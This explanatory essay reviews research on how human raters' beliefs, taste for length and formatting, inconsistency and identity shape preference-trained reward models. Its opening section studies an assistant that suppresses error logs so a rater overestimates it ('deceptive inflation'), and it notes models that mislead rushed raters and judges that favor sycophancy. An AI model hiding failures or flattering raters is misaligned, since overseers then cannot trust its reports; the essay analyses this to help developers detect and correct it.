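In the paper's main example, an assistant installs software while the rater reads only a log. Installing a graphics driver earns 1 point. The assistant can then stop or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for programming graphics chips. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages, but it loses 6 points for a hidden failure.

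Suppose the CUDA installation succeeds 10% of the time. After a hidden failure, the log shows only that the driver installed successfully, just as it would if the assistant had stopped there. A rater who thinks the two explanations are equally likely will value this log at −2, the average of 1 for stopping after the driver and −5 for a hidden failure.

| What the assistant does | True average reward | Average reward as the rater sees it |
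|---|---|---|
| Stops after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | −3.4 | −0.7 |

Hiding errors is the worst option, but it looks best to the rater. When the installation succeeds, the rater sees a success worth 11 points. When it fails, the rater sees the same log they would see if the assistant had never tried. Hiding errors therefore looks better than stopping, however suspicious the rater is. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which means a policy looks better to the rater and also makes the rater overestimate it more. The definition doesn't require any intent from the model.

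A more suspicious rater causes a different failure. If the rater thinks that 90% of such logs conceal an error, they will value the log at −4.4 points. Hiding errors then looks worth about −2.9 and trying openly −2.5, so trying openly looks best. The assistant will attempt an installation that will probably fail, just so that the rater can see it isn't hiding an error. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, where the policy gives up real reward to stop the rater from underestimating it. They prove that when none of the truly best policies looks best to the rater, any policy that does must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater.

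Expectations cause trouble only when they are wrong. A rater who knew exactly how the policy behaved, and reasoned perfectly, would judge it correctly on average even from an empty log.

Lang and colleagues tested whether a developer could correct for a rater's beliefs, using a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. In four cases where ordinary training produced a bad policy, accounting for those beliefs produced the best policy in three, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. In the fourth case, the ratings did not contain enough information. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so a developer can't tell from the ratings which of the two the rater would value more.

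Raters don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré describe a belief as a list of features, such as "the hand is holding the ball", and how strongly the rater thinks each one is present. A developer who knew that the raters believed the ball was in the hand could attribute their approval to grasping rather than to the hand's actual position. This works fully only if beliefs vary enough from case to case. If raters think that every hand near the ball is holding it, the developer can't use their ratings to separate the value of holding the ball from the value of being near it. Nobody has a list of the features that people use, so Lang and Forré suggest that future experiments draw on the internal representations of large AI models.

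### From small decision problems to chat answers

A rater's beliefs about what the model will do next should matter least when the rater compares two finished answers to the same prompt. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows that the regret model makes the same predictions as summed reward if both clips start in the same situation, every action has only one possible result, and nothing can happen after the clips end. The scores in a clip add up to the reward earned, plus the expected value of the final situation, minus the expected value of the first. Both clips share the first situation, and a finished task has no future value, so the comparison depends only on reward. The same algebra applies to the belief-based model, so the rater's opinion of the agent cancels out too.

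Most preference training of language models involves single-step decisions like these, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note. But some responses are only one step in a longer task. A clarifying question is only as useful as the reply that follows it, and a plan doesn't help much if the model can't carry it out. A rater who doubts the model might therefore reject a sensible question and reward an immediate guess. The driving study makes this plausible, but it didn't test conversations.

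Hidden work is a problem even for a single finished answer, because the rater misjudges the reward itself. Lang and colleagues point out that when ChatGPT answers from web pages, users can rate the answer without seeing those pages. A rater who can see every line of a proof but lacks the skill to check it is in much the same position. The mathematical argument also covers DPO, and later experiments have found language models that mislead raters who are short of time. The specific thresholds don't carry over to real conversations, because nobody can list all the rewards and beliefs involved.

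A model's reputation can also affect ratings directly. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each use one of six GPT or Claude models for three tasks, including writing a job-application message and inventing funny acronyms. Beforehand, each person read a web page that described the model either accurately, as a better model, or as a worse one. Those who read the "better" description initially rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who read the "worse" one. The gap narrowed after the tasks but did not close.

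The description had no detectable effect on the quality of the finished work. The evidence for this is limited because GPT-5 graded the work, and its scores matched human graders' only loosely, about as well as the human graders matched one another. Sun, Dillion and colleagues (2026), in *From Expectation to Evaluation*, also found that people gave higher scores to equally good suggestions when they expected more. The researchers call this adjustment unconscious, but a shift in scores alone can't establish that.

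These findings matter more for comparing models than for training one. In preference training, both answers often come from the same model, so a rater's general belief that the model is good raises both scores equally and cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula. A more specific belief might not cancel. For instance, a rater who trusts the model's facts may give a larger boost to the answer with more claims they can't check.

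## How do length and formatting habits become part of the reward?

Raters' taste for long answers or bold text is easier to study than their beliefs about the model, because words and bold phrases are easy to count. Researchers can therefore trace this taste from raters' choices, through the training data, to a reward model's scores.

### What people and models favor

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) compared winning and losing answers in several preference datasets. In one dataset, of about 50,000 votes from LMArena, winners averaged 192 words and losers 160. Bold text appeared in 7.6% of winners and 4.5% of losers, and lists appeared in 38.8% of winners and 31.7% of losers. Winners also had more exclamation marks and more often took an affirmative tone. Movva and colleagues also found that answers with Markdown tend to win on LMArena.

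GPT-4 leaned the same way as people, usually more strongly. In about 170,000 comparisons that GPT-4 judged, 42.8% of winners and 16.8% of losers contained bold text. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 also favors emojis and links and that people don't, but the figures for people are less clear. Emojis appeared in 0.73% of the answers that won human votes and 0.62% of those that lost. That gap is tiny, but it is proportionally as large as the gap for exclamation marks, which the paper counts as a human preference. People and GPT-4 also judged different answers to different prompts, so the comparison is rough.

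Raters' preference for longer answers has a limit. In *CHEEMS*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) had 29 professional raters compare answers in Chinese. When two answers differed moderately in length, both the raters and GPT-4o tended to pick the longer one, but when the difference was very large, the raters tended to pick the shorter one.

Wen and colleagues call these preferences "not very pronounced", which fits the average lengths for human raters. In the study's training data, the answers people chose averaged 440 characters, and the ones they rejected averaged 433. For GPT-4o, the averages were 458 and 394, even though its instructions were not to let length affect its judgment. Wen and colleagues then balanced GPT-4o's labels so that the longer answer was chosen as often as it was rejected. A reward model trained on the balanced labels matched people's choices in 76.8% of comparisons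 for real users' prompts, up from 74.3%.

### Why a correlation is not enough

Movva and colleagues adjusted for length because formatting is more common in long answers. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) shows how much such adjustments matter. The researchers analyzed 137,113 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where users choose between answers from two anonymous models. They used the Bradley–Terry model with extra terms for how the answers look.

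When the formula included only list items, an answer with a lead of one standard deviation in them had 16.8% higher odds of winning (odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing). The figure fell to 6.6% when the formula also included bold text, headers, emojis and code blocks, and to 1.7%, too small to distinguish from zero, when length and vocabulary were added. The figure for bold text fell by a smaller proportion, from 27.0% to 19.0% and then to 11.0%. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, 11% higher odds give the one with more bold text a 52.6% chance of winning.

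These estimates already adjust for some models being better than others. Without that adjustment, the last figure for bold text would be 29.1%, because the models that people prefer also format more. Those models may rank highly because voters like formatting, or better models may write better answers and happen to format them. Zilinskas and colleagues say their votes can't separate these explanations. Separating them requires changing the formatting while keeping the content the same.

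### Changing one feature at a time

A counterfactual pair consists of two versions of one answer that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature. Researchers usually make one by having a language model rewrite an answer with one change, but the model changes other things too.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with a feature that shouldn't matter: whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that did, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite those reviews to start with a consonant. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, as if the opening vowel had lowered it by two points. In fact, GPT-4o had also corrected the typos without being asked.

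Their solution is to rewrite the answer a second time, back to its original state, and to compare the two rewrites. The review that started with a vowel again also scored −5.6, so the estimated effect was zero, as it should be. In general, let Re(y, 1) be answer y rewritten to have the feature and Re(y, 0) be the answer rewritten to lack it. For an answer that starts without the feature, the estimated effect is

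R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)),

where R is the reward model's score. The original answer's score drops out. If the rewriter's stray changes add the same amount to everything it touches, that amount appears in both terms and cancels.

Reber and colleagues prove that the average of such differences is correct under two assumptions. The stray changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of the feature. Correcting typos fits these assumptions well. Length probably fits them less well, because a model that lengthens an answer adds material that it may not cut when it shortens the answer again.

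With the correction, the estimated effect of length on several real reward models was much smaller than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggested. Reber and colleagues argue that the length bias reported for these models may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. The bias can also favor shorter answers. Four of the five reward models in *One Bias After Another* (2026) were worse at picking the correct solution to a math problem when it was the wordy one.

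Zhang and colleagues took answers that had a feature, such as bold text, links or emojis, and paired each with a copy that had the feature removed. GPT-4 Turbo picked the version with bold text in 89.5% of 200 pairs and the version with a link in 87%. Reward models varied widely, and one picked bold text 95.5% of the time but emojis 15% of the time. No people judged these pairs, so the results can't show whether a model had copied a human preference or gone beyond it.

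### The same pairs, judged by people and by models

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, filled that gap. They studied five features:

- length
- structure, meaning lists and similar formatting
- jargon
- sycophancy
- vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones

For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions, had GPT-4o answer each one, and rewrote each answer twice, as Reber and colleagues recommend. Three people judged each pair, with ties allowed, and the majority decided. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because those questions needed expert knowledge. They then ran the same pairs through four reward models, all trained on the Skywork data collection.

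On average, the reward models' choice conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The models picked the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people picked it 33.7% of the time. The models picked the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time and people 20.9%, so the models didn't favor jargon overall but rejected it much less often than people did. Three commercial language models used as judges erred elsewhere, picking the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of cases, while people picked it in about half.

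Some of the conflict comes from disagreement among the raters. On length, the paper's agreement figures imply that the three raters were unanimous on only about one pair in six, even with ties and split votes excluded. If each had tossed a coin, they would have been unanimous on one pair in four. The raters clearly leaned toward shorter answers overall, but many individual verdicts could have gone the other way with a different third rater, and no reward model could have matched those verdicts reliably.

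### From the labels to the scores

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the reward models' leanings in 2,500 examples from the Skywork collection. Skywork pools several datasets, and the researchers treat its labels as human choices. When only one of two answers had list formatting, that answer won 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%.

The Bradley–Terry formula turns a 65.5% win rate into a lead of 0.64 points. A reward model that learned exactly this lead would score the structured version 0.64 points higher in every counterfactual pair that differs only in structure, so it would always favor that version. A lean of about two to one in the labels would become a fixed rule, even though the model fits the data correctly. The four reward models came close to this, favoring the structured version in 89.5% of pairs.

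The same effect complicates another of the paper's results. On the counterfactual pairs, having more of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. The opposite signs are good evidence that the models reward things people don't want. The sizes are harder to compare because people's choices contain random error, which pulls a correlation toward zero, whereas a reward model gives the same answer the same score every time.

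The training labels don't easily explain why the reward models favored long and vague answers so much more than people did. For length, sycophancy and vagueness, the link with being preferred was about as weak or negative in the training examples as on the counterfactual pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that the models amplify subtle patterns in the data, but they don't identify which ones.

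Zhang and colleagues showed that labels can create a preference for formatting. After they removed every pair containing a list from a training set, the resulting reward model chose the version with a list in 51% of test pairs, which is close to chance. The figure rose to 71.5% when they added pairs in which an answer with a list beat the same answer without one, even though these made up only 0.14% of the data, or about one pair in 700. At 0.7% of the data, it reached 77.5%. For bold text, the figure rose from 57.5% to 88% when the added pairs made up 0.7% of the data.

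Ordinary labels probably have less effect than the labels on the added pairs, where only the list could explain the rater's choice. Two natural answers differ in many ways, any of which could explain it. Even so, a developer can't assume that a habit is harmless because few labels show it, especially since the next stage of training pushes the policy toward whatever scores well.

### Why people favor a feature in the wild and reject it in isolation

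Responses with more jargon won slightly more than half the time in the training data, but people chose them in only a fifth of the counterfactual pairs. Both results are possible even if people's tastes stay the same.

Suppose raters dislike jargon enough to take half a point off an answer that uses it, but answers with jargon usually come from a better-informed model and gain a full point for accuracy. An answer with jargon then scores half a point higher than one without it and wins 62% of the time. If someone adds jargon to a plain answer and changes nothing else, the new version scores half a point lower than the original and beats it only 38% of the time.

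A reward model trained only on natural pairs cannot correctly split the half point between accuracy and jargon. Technical words are easier to detect than accuracy, so the model may reward the words instead. If it does, it will favor the version with added jargon, which people reject.

Another explanation, from Bharadwaj and colleagues, is that a feature stands out more when nothing else differs. The setting may also have mattered, because their raters had to justify each choice in writing, and "it uses needless technical terms" is an easy reason to defend. The correlation between structure and human choices moved in the opposite direction. It was substantially higher on the counterfactual pairs than in the training data, so people seem to like structure more when other differences are removed.

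### Teaching a reward model to ignore the habit

As a remedy, Bharadwaj and colleagues propose adding counterfactual training data. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as heavy jargon, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to include it. The new pair kept the old label, so the answer with the feature was the rejected one. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature.

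Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on the RewardBench test hardly changed. The change in disagreement varied widely between features, as the table shows in percentage points.

| Feature | How often the model picks the version with more of the feature | Disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
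| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only vagueness and jargon clearly improved. The method always puts the feature in the rejected response, whether or not people like it, so it lowers the score for all five features. This helps if the reward model overvalued the feature, but otherwise does harm. Before this training, the reward models matched people on structure and scored sycophancy lower than people did, and the training seems to have moved them further from human judgments on both. Developers therefore need human judgments on pairs that isolate each feature to learn which ones the model overvalues before they use this method.

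Deleting formatted examples from the training data works badly. When Zhang and colleagues removed every pair that contained bold text or lists, they lost 57% of their data. The resulting reward model had almost no formatting bias, but its accuracy on RewardBench's harder chat questions fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. A reward model that gives each answer two scores worked better. Training makes the sum of the scores predict raters' choices, while it pushes one score to track the amount of formatting and the other to be unrelated to it. The developer then uses only the unrelated score. This model also had almost no formatting bias, and its accuracy on the harder questions was 72.8%.

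Any remedy aimed at one feature may move the problem elsewhere. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty for long answers. The answers became shorter but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions, which didn't happen without the penalty. They also reviewed 30 published works on such remedies and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out this kind of shift. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested their remedy on reward models but didn't use those models to train a policy, so they couldn't have seen such an effect.

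### When formatting is a real virtue

Formatting often helps the reader. Numbered steps make a recipe easier to follow, and a rater who chooses them is judging well. Reward models also came closer to people on structure than on any other feature, with about 15% disagreement. People and models each picked the structured version in roughly nine pairs out of ten.

That is fairly strong evidence that people like structure for its own sake, with two reservations. The instructions told raters to pay close attention to formatting, which may have led them to give it more weight. The paper's appendix also repeats the prompt for removing sycophancy where the prompt for removing structure should be. This is presumably a copying error, but if GPT-4o received that prompt, the pairs did not isolate structure.

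Readers' liking for formatting doesn't prove that it helps them, but Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that suggests it does. Across 103 studies with 12,201 participants, devices such as headings and emphasis in teaching materials helped people, on average, remember what they had read and apply it. The participants were there to learn and weren't choosing between two answers, but some of the benefit probably carries over to chat sites.

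Formatting also seems to help a response win mainly when it suits the task. On Compar:IA, code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds of winning for programming requests and 6.1% lower odds for writing tasks. Bold text was most strongly associated with winning in requests for advice and showed no benefit in translation. Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the requests by keyword, so these figures are only suggestive. If they are right, a reward model that learned one average bonus for code blocks would score them too low in programming answers and too high in essays.

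A longer answer may be more complete, but a test can separate a preference for length from a preference for completeness. *Judging the Judges* (2026) asked language models acting as judges to choose between an answer and a padded copy, and between a complete answer and a shortened one. Three of the judges leaned toward the padded copy, although they recognized the complete answer in at least 88% of cases. Claude leaned slightly against the padded copy and recognized the complete answer in 96% of cases, so a judge can value completeness without favoring length.

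Zilinskas and colleagues compared a site's ranking of models with the results of seven ability tests, before and after correcting the ranking for the effect of formatting on votes. The corrected ranking agreed slightly less well with all seven, though each difference was small enough to be chance. If votes for formatting were pure bias, the correction should have improved the agreement, so formatting may carry some information about how capable a model is. The tests don't measure whether formatting makes an answer easier to read.

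Voters may also judge quality by formatting when they have little else to go on. When people voted after a single exchange, using more bold text than the opponent was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning, compared with only 7.4% after a longer conversation. Users decide whether to continue, so the two groups of votes may differ in other ways. Zilinskas and colleagues propose that voting sites add and remove formatting at random while keeping the content fixed, which would show how much formatting still influences people once they know the models better.

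## What happens when the same rater judges the same thing differently?

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater can choose answer A today and answer B tomorrow. The model treats the change as chance variation around a fixed gap between the two answers' scores, which makes sense only if the gap describes a preference the rater has. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on sixty years of research on surveys and decision-making to argue that raters often have no such preference, or have one that depends on how and when they are asked.

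### Four kinds of response

A non-attitude is a response from someone who holds no opinion on the question. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when the same people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues were only weakly correlated. Many of them apparently had no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. To look for non-attitudes, a developer can show raters the same item again later. A rater who repeats only about half of their choices between two answers is no more consistent than someone choosing at random.

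People form a constructed preference on the spot, from whatever considerations come to mind. In a 1971 experiment, people chose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they had turned down. In another experiment, people chose differently when they read about a 90% survival rate than a 10% mortality rate, although the two mean the same thing. The check for constructed preferences is to reword an item without changing its meaning and see whether the response changes.

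A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the measuring, as when a rater misunderstands the scale or doesn't read the answer. Survey researchers know that some people do just enough to get through a questionnaire, for instance by picking whichever answer comes first. Reversing the order of the answers exposes this, because such a rater will then pick a different one.

A genuine preference can be weak or half-formed, but it should stay much the same over time and across equivalent wordings of a question, fit the person's related opinions, and predict what they do.

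Non-attitudes and constructed preferences can look identical in the data. Ghafouri and colleagues separate them by asking whether the content gives anyone a reason to have a preference. They classify conflicting scores for a routine greeting as a non-attitude, and those for a neutral answer to a controversial question as a constructed preference. The distinction matters because they would exclude non-attitudes from training, but address constructed preferences by asking the question better.

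### What a consistent rater can hide

All of these checks detect only change, so they miss raters who consistently apply their own reading of the instructions. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third may look for advice the user can act on. Each would give the same scores a month later and pass every check, but averaging their scores would combine ratings of three different qualities.

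In a case study of human labeling, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found that some raters were consistently stricter than others when they evaluated other people's labels. Stable tendencies like this explained much of the disagreement that might otherwise seem to come from ambiguous items.

To find out whether raters read a criterion differently, a developer can interview them or test whether particular items work differently for different groups. Clearer instructions may be enough if raters only disagree about what "helpful" means, but if they disagree about values, the developer may want a model that adapts to each user.

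### Scores that changed

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two public datasets. In the first, from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), people wrote their own prompts and scored the answers with a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded each position as a number from 1 to 100, which the rater never saw. In the second, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people each scored the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

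Ghafouri and colleagues found pairs of similar prompts in each dataset that the same person had given scores for, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

Some of the changes were extreme. One PRISM rater scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored the same accurate explanation of the rules of geocaching at 89 and then 15. In PluriHarms, one rater scored a request for dangerous technical instructions at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

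The researchers then examined 44 inconsistent pairs from PRISM in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one of the artifacts, the model had only repeated the user's prompt, and the rater scored it 47 one time and 1 the other.

### How much of this is inconsistency?

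The larger counts include many cases in which a rater had good reason to give different scores. Of the 136 PRISM pairs, 65 had identical answers. In the other 71, the rater scored two different answers, and one may have been better.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of their own pairs, almost three times the pooled figure of 19.9%. The two figures seem to come from different sets of pairs, which may explain the gap. In an appendix, the researchers apply the same similarity threshold to PRISM but list 43,933 pairs instead of 683, and 54.9% of those are inconsistent, which is close to the median. They don't explain why the sets differ so much in size.

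The larger set may consist mostly of different answers to the same prompt. PRISM raters scored answers from up to four models to each opening prompt, according to *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The inconsistency rate in the larger set also stays at 54% to 55% whether the prompts are identical or only loosely similar, so differences between prompts can't explain much of it. If so, the 56.4% mainly reflects how often people score one answer well above another, and doesn't mean that the typical rater contradicts themselves more than half the time.

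The PluriHarms count has a similar problem. It uses only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that the prompts in four of them differed in harmfulness. Those four pairs supply 392 of the 673 comparisons. In 27% of the 392, or about 106 cases, the rater scored the worse prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected. The 240 cases counted as inconsistent include these.

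The three pairs with equivalent prompts are better evidence. Scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of those comparisons, and in 24.2% of those involving the dangerous technical request. The average score for that request was 15 points lower for one wording than for the other. Carelessness alone would not shift scores in the same direction, so either the wording swayed people or they saw a real difference that the researcher who classified the pairs missed. Ghafouri and colleagues found a similar effect in a survey with only 15 participants.

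The 44 identical cases are the strictest test, but an odd sample. PRISM did not repeat items on purpose, so these cases arose by chance. A rater might type the same thing twice and get the same reply. After the opening turn of a conversation, raters also scored two answers from the same model to each prompt. If those two answers were identical, different scores would not show a change over time. Chance repeats are most likely in short exchanges such as greetings and thanks, which make up 18 of the 44 cases. Only 4 involve contested values, where Ghafouri and colleagues think the problem matters most. The three scores for "Hello" form three pairs, so the rater who gave them probably accounts for three of the cases. The researchers also selected only cases where the scores differed, so the 44 can't show how often raters are consistent.

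A changed score doesn't always mean a changed preference. A rater might give a greeting 100 when it appears beside three dull answers and 50 when it appears beside a warmer one. If a rater raises every answer's score by the same amount, the order of the answers and the preference labels made from it stay the same. People also use scales very differently. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, found that some raters gave the highest or lowest possible score 10% of the time and others up to 81%. Raters agreed with one another more when they compared two items than when they scored items one at a time.

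### Do people repeat their choices?

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested preference labels directly by having ten people repeat a total of 75 comparisons between AI answers after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of cases. This rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. With only 29 comparisons in the "slightly better" group, 58.6% is too close to 50% to rule out random choice.

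A repeat rate of 68% sounds low, but it is compatible with a fairly clear preference. Suppose a rater picks the answer they like better with probability p each time. The chance that they make the same choice twice is

p² + (1 − p)²,

which equals 68% when p is 80%. The same 68% would also result if the rater had a fixed preference on 36% of the pairs and tossed a coin on the rest. Two rounds of choices can't tell us which of these is true, although Ghafouri and colleagues would call the first case a weak preference worth training on and the second mostly non-attitudes.

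A rater with no opinion who chose at random would mostly waste the developer's money. Raters do more damage when they fall back on a habit, such as picking the longer answer.

Raters may also change their choice because both answers are good enough. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge AI answers to locally relevant questions. Each question had three answers, and three people marked each answer as acceptable or not. For 85 of the 107 questions, at least two answers won majority approval. A rater who finds two answers acceptable but has to pick one could easily choose differently from day to day without changing their standards.

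Kirk and colleagues found that people can be inconsistent within one sitting. Participants talked to four models at once, then scored and ranked them. The model they scored highest was also the one they ranked first in 68.8% of trials, where chance would give 25%. Yet 92% of the participants agreed that a description they had written two years earlier of the AI behavior they wanted still reflected their preferences. The contrast suggests that people's general wishes are steadier than their judgments of particular answers, although endorsing your own words is easier than making the same judgment again from scratch.

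Consistency also depends on the question. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that raters' judgments of how similar two answers were stayed highly stable when they judged the same pair again with the order reversed. Similarity is largely a property of the texts, so raters have less room to construct a preference.

### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency shifts judgments in one direction. When they divided the PluriHarms raters into more and less consistent halves, the more consistent half gave harm scores averaging 13.19 points higher. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and their average harm score was −0.65.

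This analysis does not use repeated judgments, however. Language models sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or child harm, and the researchers calculated for each rater and theme

inconsistency = (variance of the rater's scores within the theme) / (average variance of random sets of the rater's scores).

A value near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. But Li and colleagues designed their prompts to range from benign to clearly harmful, so two prompts on the same theme can deserve very different scores.

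Suppose a strict rater and a lenient rater each score six requests about weapons and six about cooking. The strict rater gives 100 to every weapons request and 0 to every cooking request. The lenient rater gives 100 only to the three most dangerous weapons requests and 0 to everything else. Neither has contradicted themselves, but the strict rater has an average score of 50 and an inconsistency of 0 on weapons, while the lenient rater has an average of 25 and an inconsistency of about 1.5. Differences in strictness could therefore produce the reported correlation even if every rater were perfectly reliable.

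The researchers then tested how much filtering raters by consistency would change the labels. They repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50. Drawing only from the consistent half changed the label for 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11.3%. Drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it for 11 prompts. The paper's headline claim is that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. That figure seems to add the two results together, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%.

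Using only a random half of the raters would have flipped some labels too, but the paper does not report how many. Flips are also unusually likely in PluriHarms because Li and colleagues chose many borderline prompts.

If consistent raters really are stricter, removing everyone else would make the training data stricter but not necessarily more accurate, and a developer would need a separate reason to want stricter data. Removing raters might also be the wrong fix, since inconsistency varied more between themes than between raters, and traits such as age, education and politics predicted almost none of it. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters, or weighting them by consistency, would improve a trained reward model.

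### Order, layout and preparation

Position strongly affected the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment, but it has had little effect on raters in recent studies. Kirk and colleagues placed their four models in random positions on the screen. People ranked the model in the last position best in 28.6% of trials, and each of the others best in 23% to 24%. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found no tendency to choose either the first or the second of two answers. Order matters more when an AI supplies the labels. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play the same participants, it ranked the model in the first position best in 44.9% of its conversations.

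The design of the task can also change the labels. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) found that people labeled hate speech differently depending on how the researchers arranged the questions on the screen. Such effects are errors if there is one correct label, but if the labels from each layout are equally valid, whoever designs the form partly decides what the model will learn.

What raters do before rating may also affect their ratings. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), 60 people did a harm-rating task that included a step meant to draw on their lived experience, and 44 others did the task without it. The average harm rating was 3.12 with the step and 2.78 without it (p = 0.029). The difference was at least as large among people with no lived experience of the subject, so relevant memories can't fully explain it.

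Raters may also change because they come to understand the task better. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two people scored 250 texts a second time for how subjective they were. Each person's new scores matched their old ones only moderately, and less closely than the two people's scores matched each other (a correlation of 0.678). Random slips would not bring two people closer together, so something they shared had probably changed, such as their idea of what counts as subjective.

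### Could strain change what raters reward?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that stressful or distressing working conditions can change a rater's mood, attention and emotional control for long enough to affect their choices. They have proposed an audit to test this, but there are no results so far.

The indirect evidence comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, where workers have had to view violent and abusive material quickly, with little support and insecure contracts. If a contractor also assigns raters to that work, they could still be under strain from it when they compare answers. Comparing answers to prompts about abuse or suicide could also cause strain. There is little public evidence about how often either happens.

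Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect raters under strain to favor answers that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them without conditions, and put off practical advice. They base this on research suggesting that people use their current feelings as evidence when they judge things, and that distress makes people seek closeness and safety.

If strained raters produce a share f of the labels, and strain raises the chance that they choose a certain kind of answer by δ, the overall chance rises by f × δ. With 20% of labels affected and a shift of 15 percentage points, that is 3 points. The shift would be harder to measure if raters shared working conditions, because their judgments could be correlated. For example, if 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. These values are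 illustrative, and nobody has measured them in preference data.

Showing raters the same item twice might not reveal the problem, because a rater who is under strain both times may well make the same choice. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk instead suggest looking for choices that drift during a session or as distressing prompts become more common, after accounting for changes in topic, model and instructions. Their most direct prediction is that raters prefer unconditional validation more as they see more distressing content. Testing this requires records that only companies hold.

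Outside researchers can examine the trained models, but this gives much weaker evidence. The proposed audit uses 200 prompts to check whether the predicted emotional style appears mainly when users describe distress or loneliness. A company could produce the same pattern by deliberately training its model to be warmer with distressed users. The planned pilot tests the hypothesis even less directly, because it uses versions of the open model Tulu 3, and GPT-4o, not people, rated the new comparisons in that model's preference training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the pilot only as a test of their measuring tools.

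An experiment could compare raters' choices under neutral and stressful conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that it would need ethical review because it could retraumatize participants.

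## Does it matter who the rater is?

A rater can be consistent and still judge differently from everyone else. If a few such people supply most of the data, a model may learn their habits along with the task. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) raised this problem for datasets that test language understanding. They studied people who wrote questions or sentences for training and testing models, rather than raters.

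Geva and colleagues used three datasets that test science knowledge (OpenBookQA), everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA), and the ability to judge whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). They trained BERT, an early Google language model, with and without a code identifying each example's writer.

| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Accuracy without the code | Accuracy with the code | Largest drop on unseen writers |
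|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% | 23 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% | 10 points |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% | 5 points |

Accuracy rose on all three datasets even though the code contains no science or logic, but the small gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance (p = 0.12). BERT could also learn to recognize writers from their text. It scored between 0.76 and 0.91 (1 is perfect) for the five most productive CommonsenseQA writers, but below 0.5 for those in MNLI.

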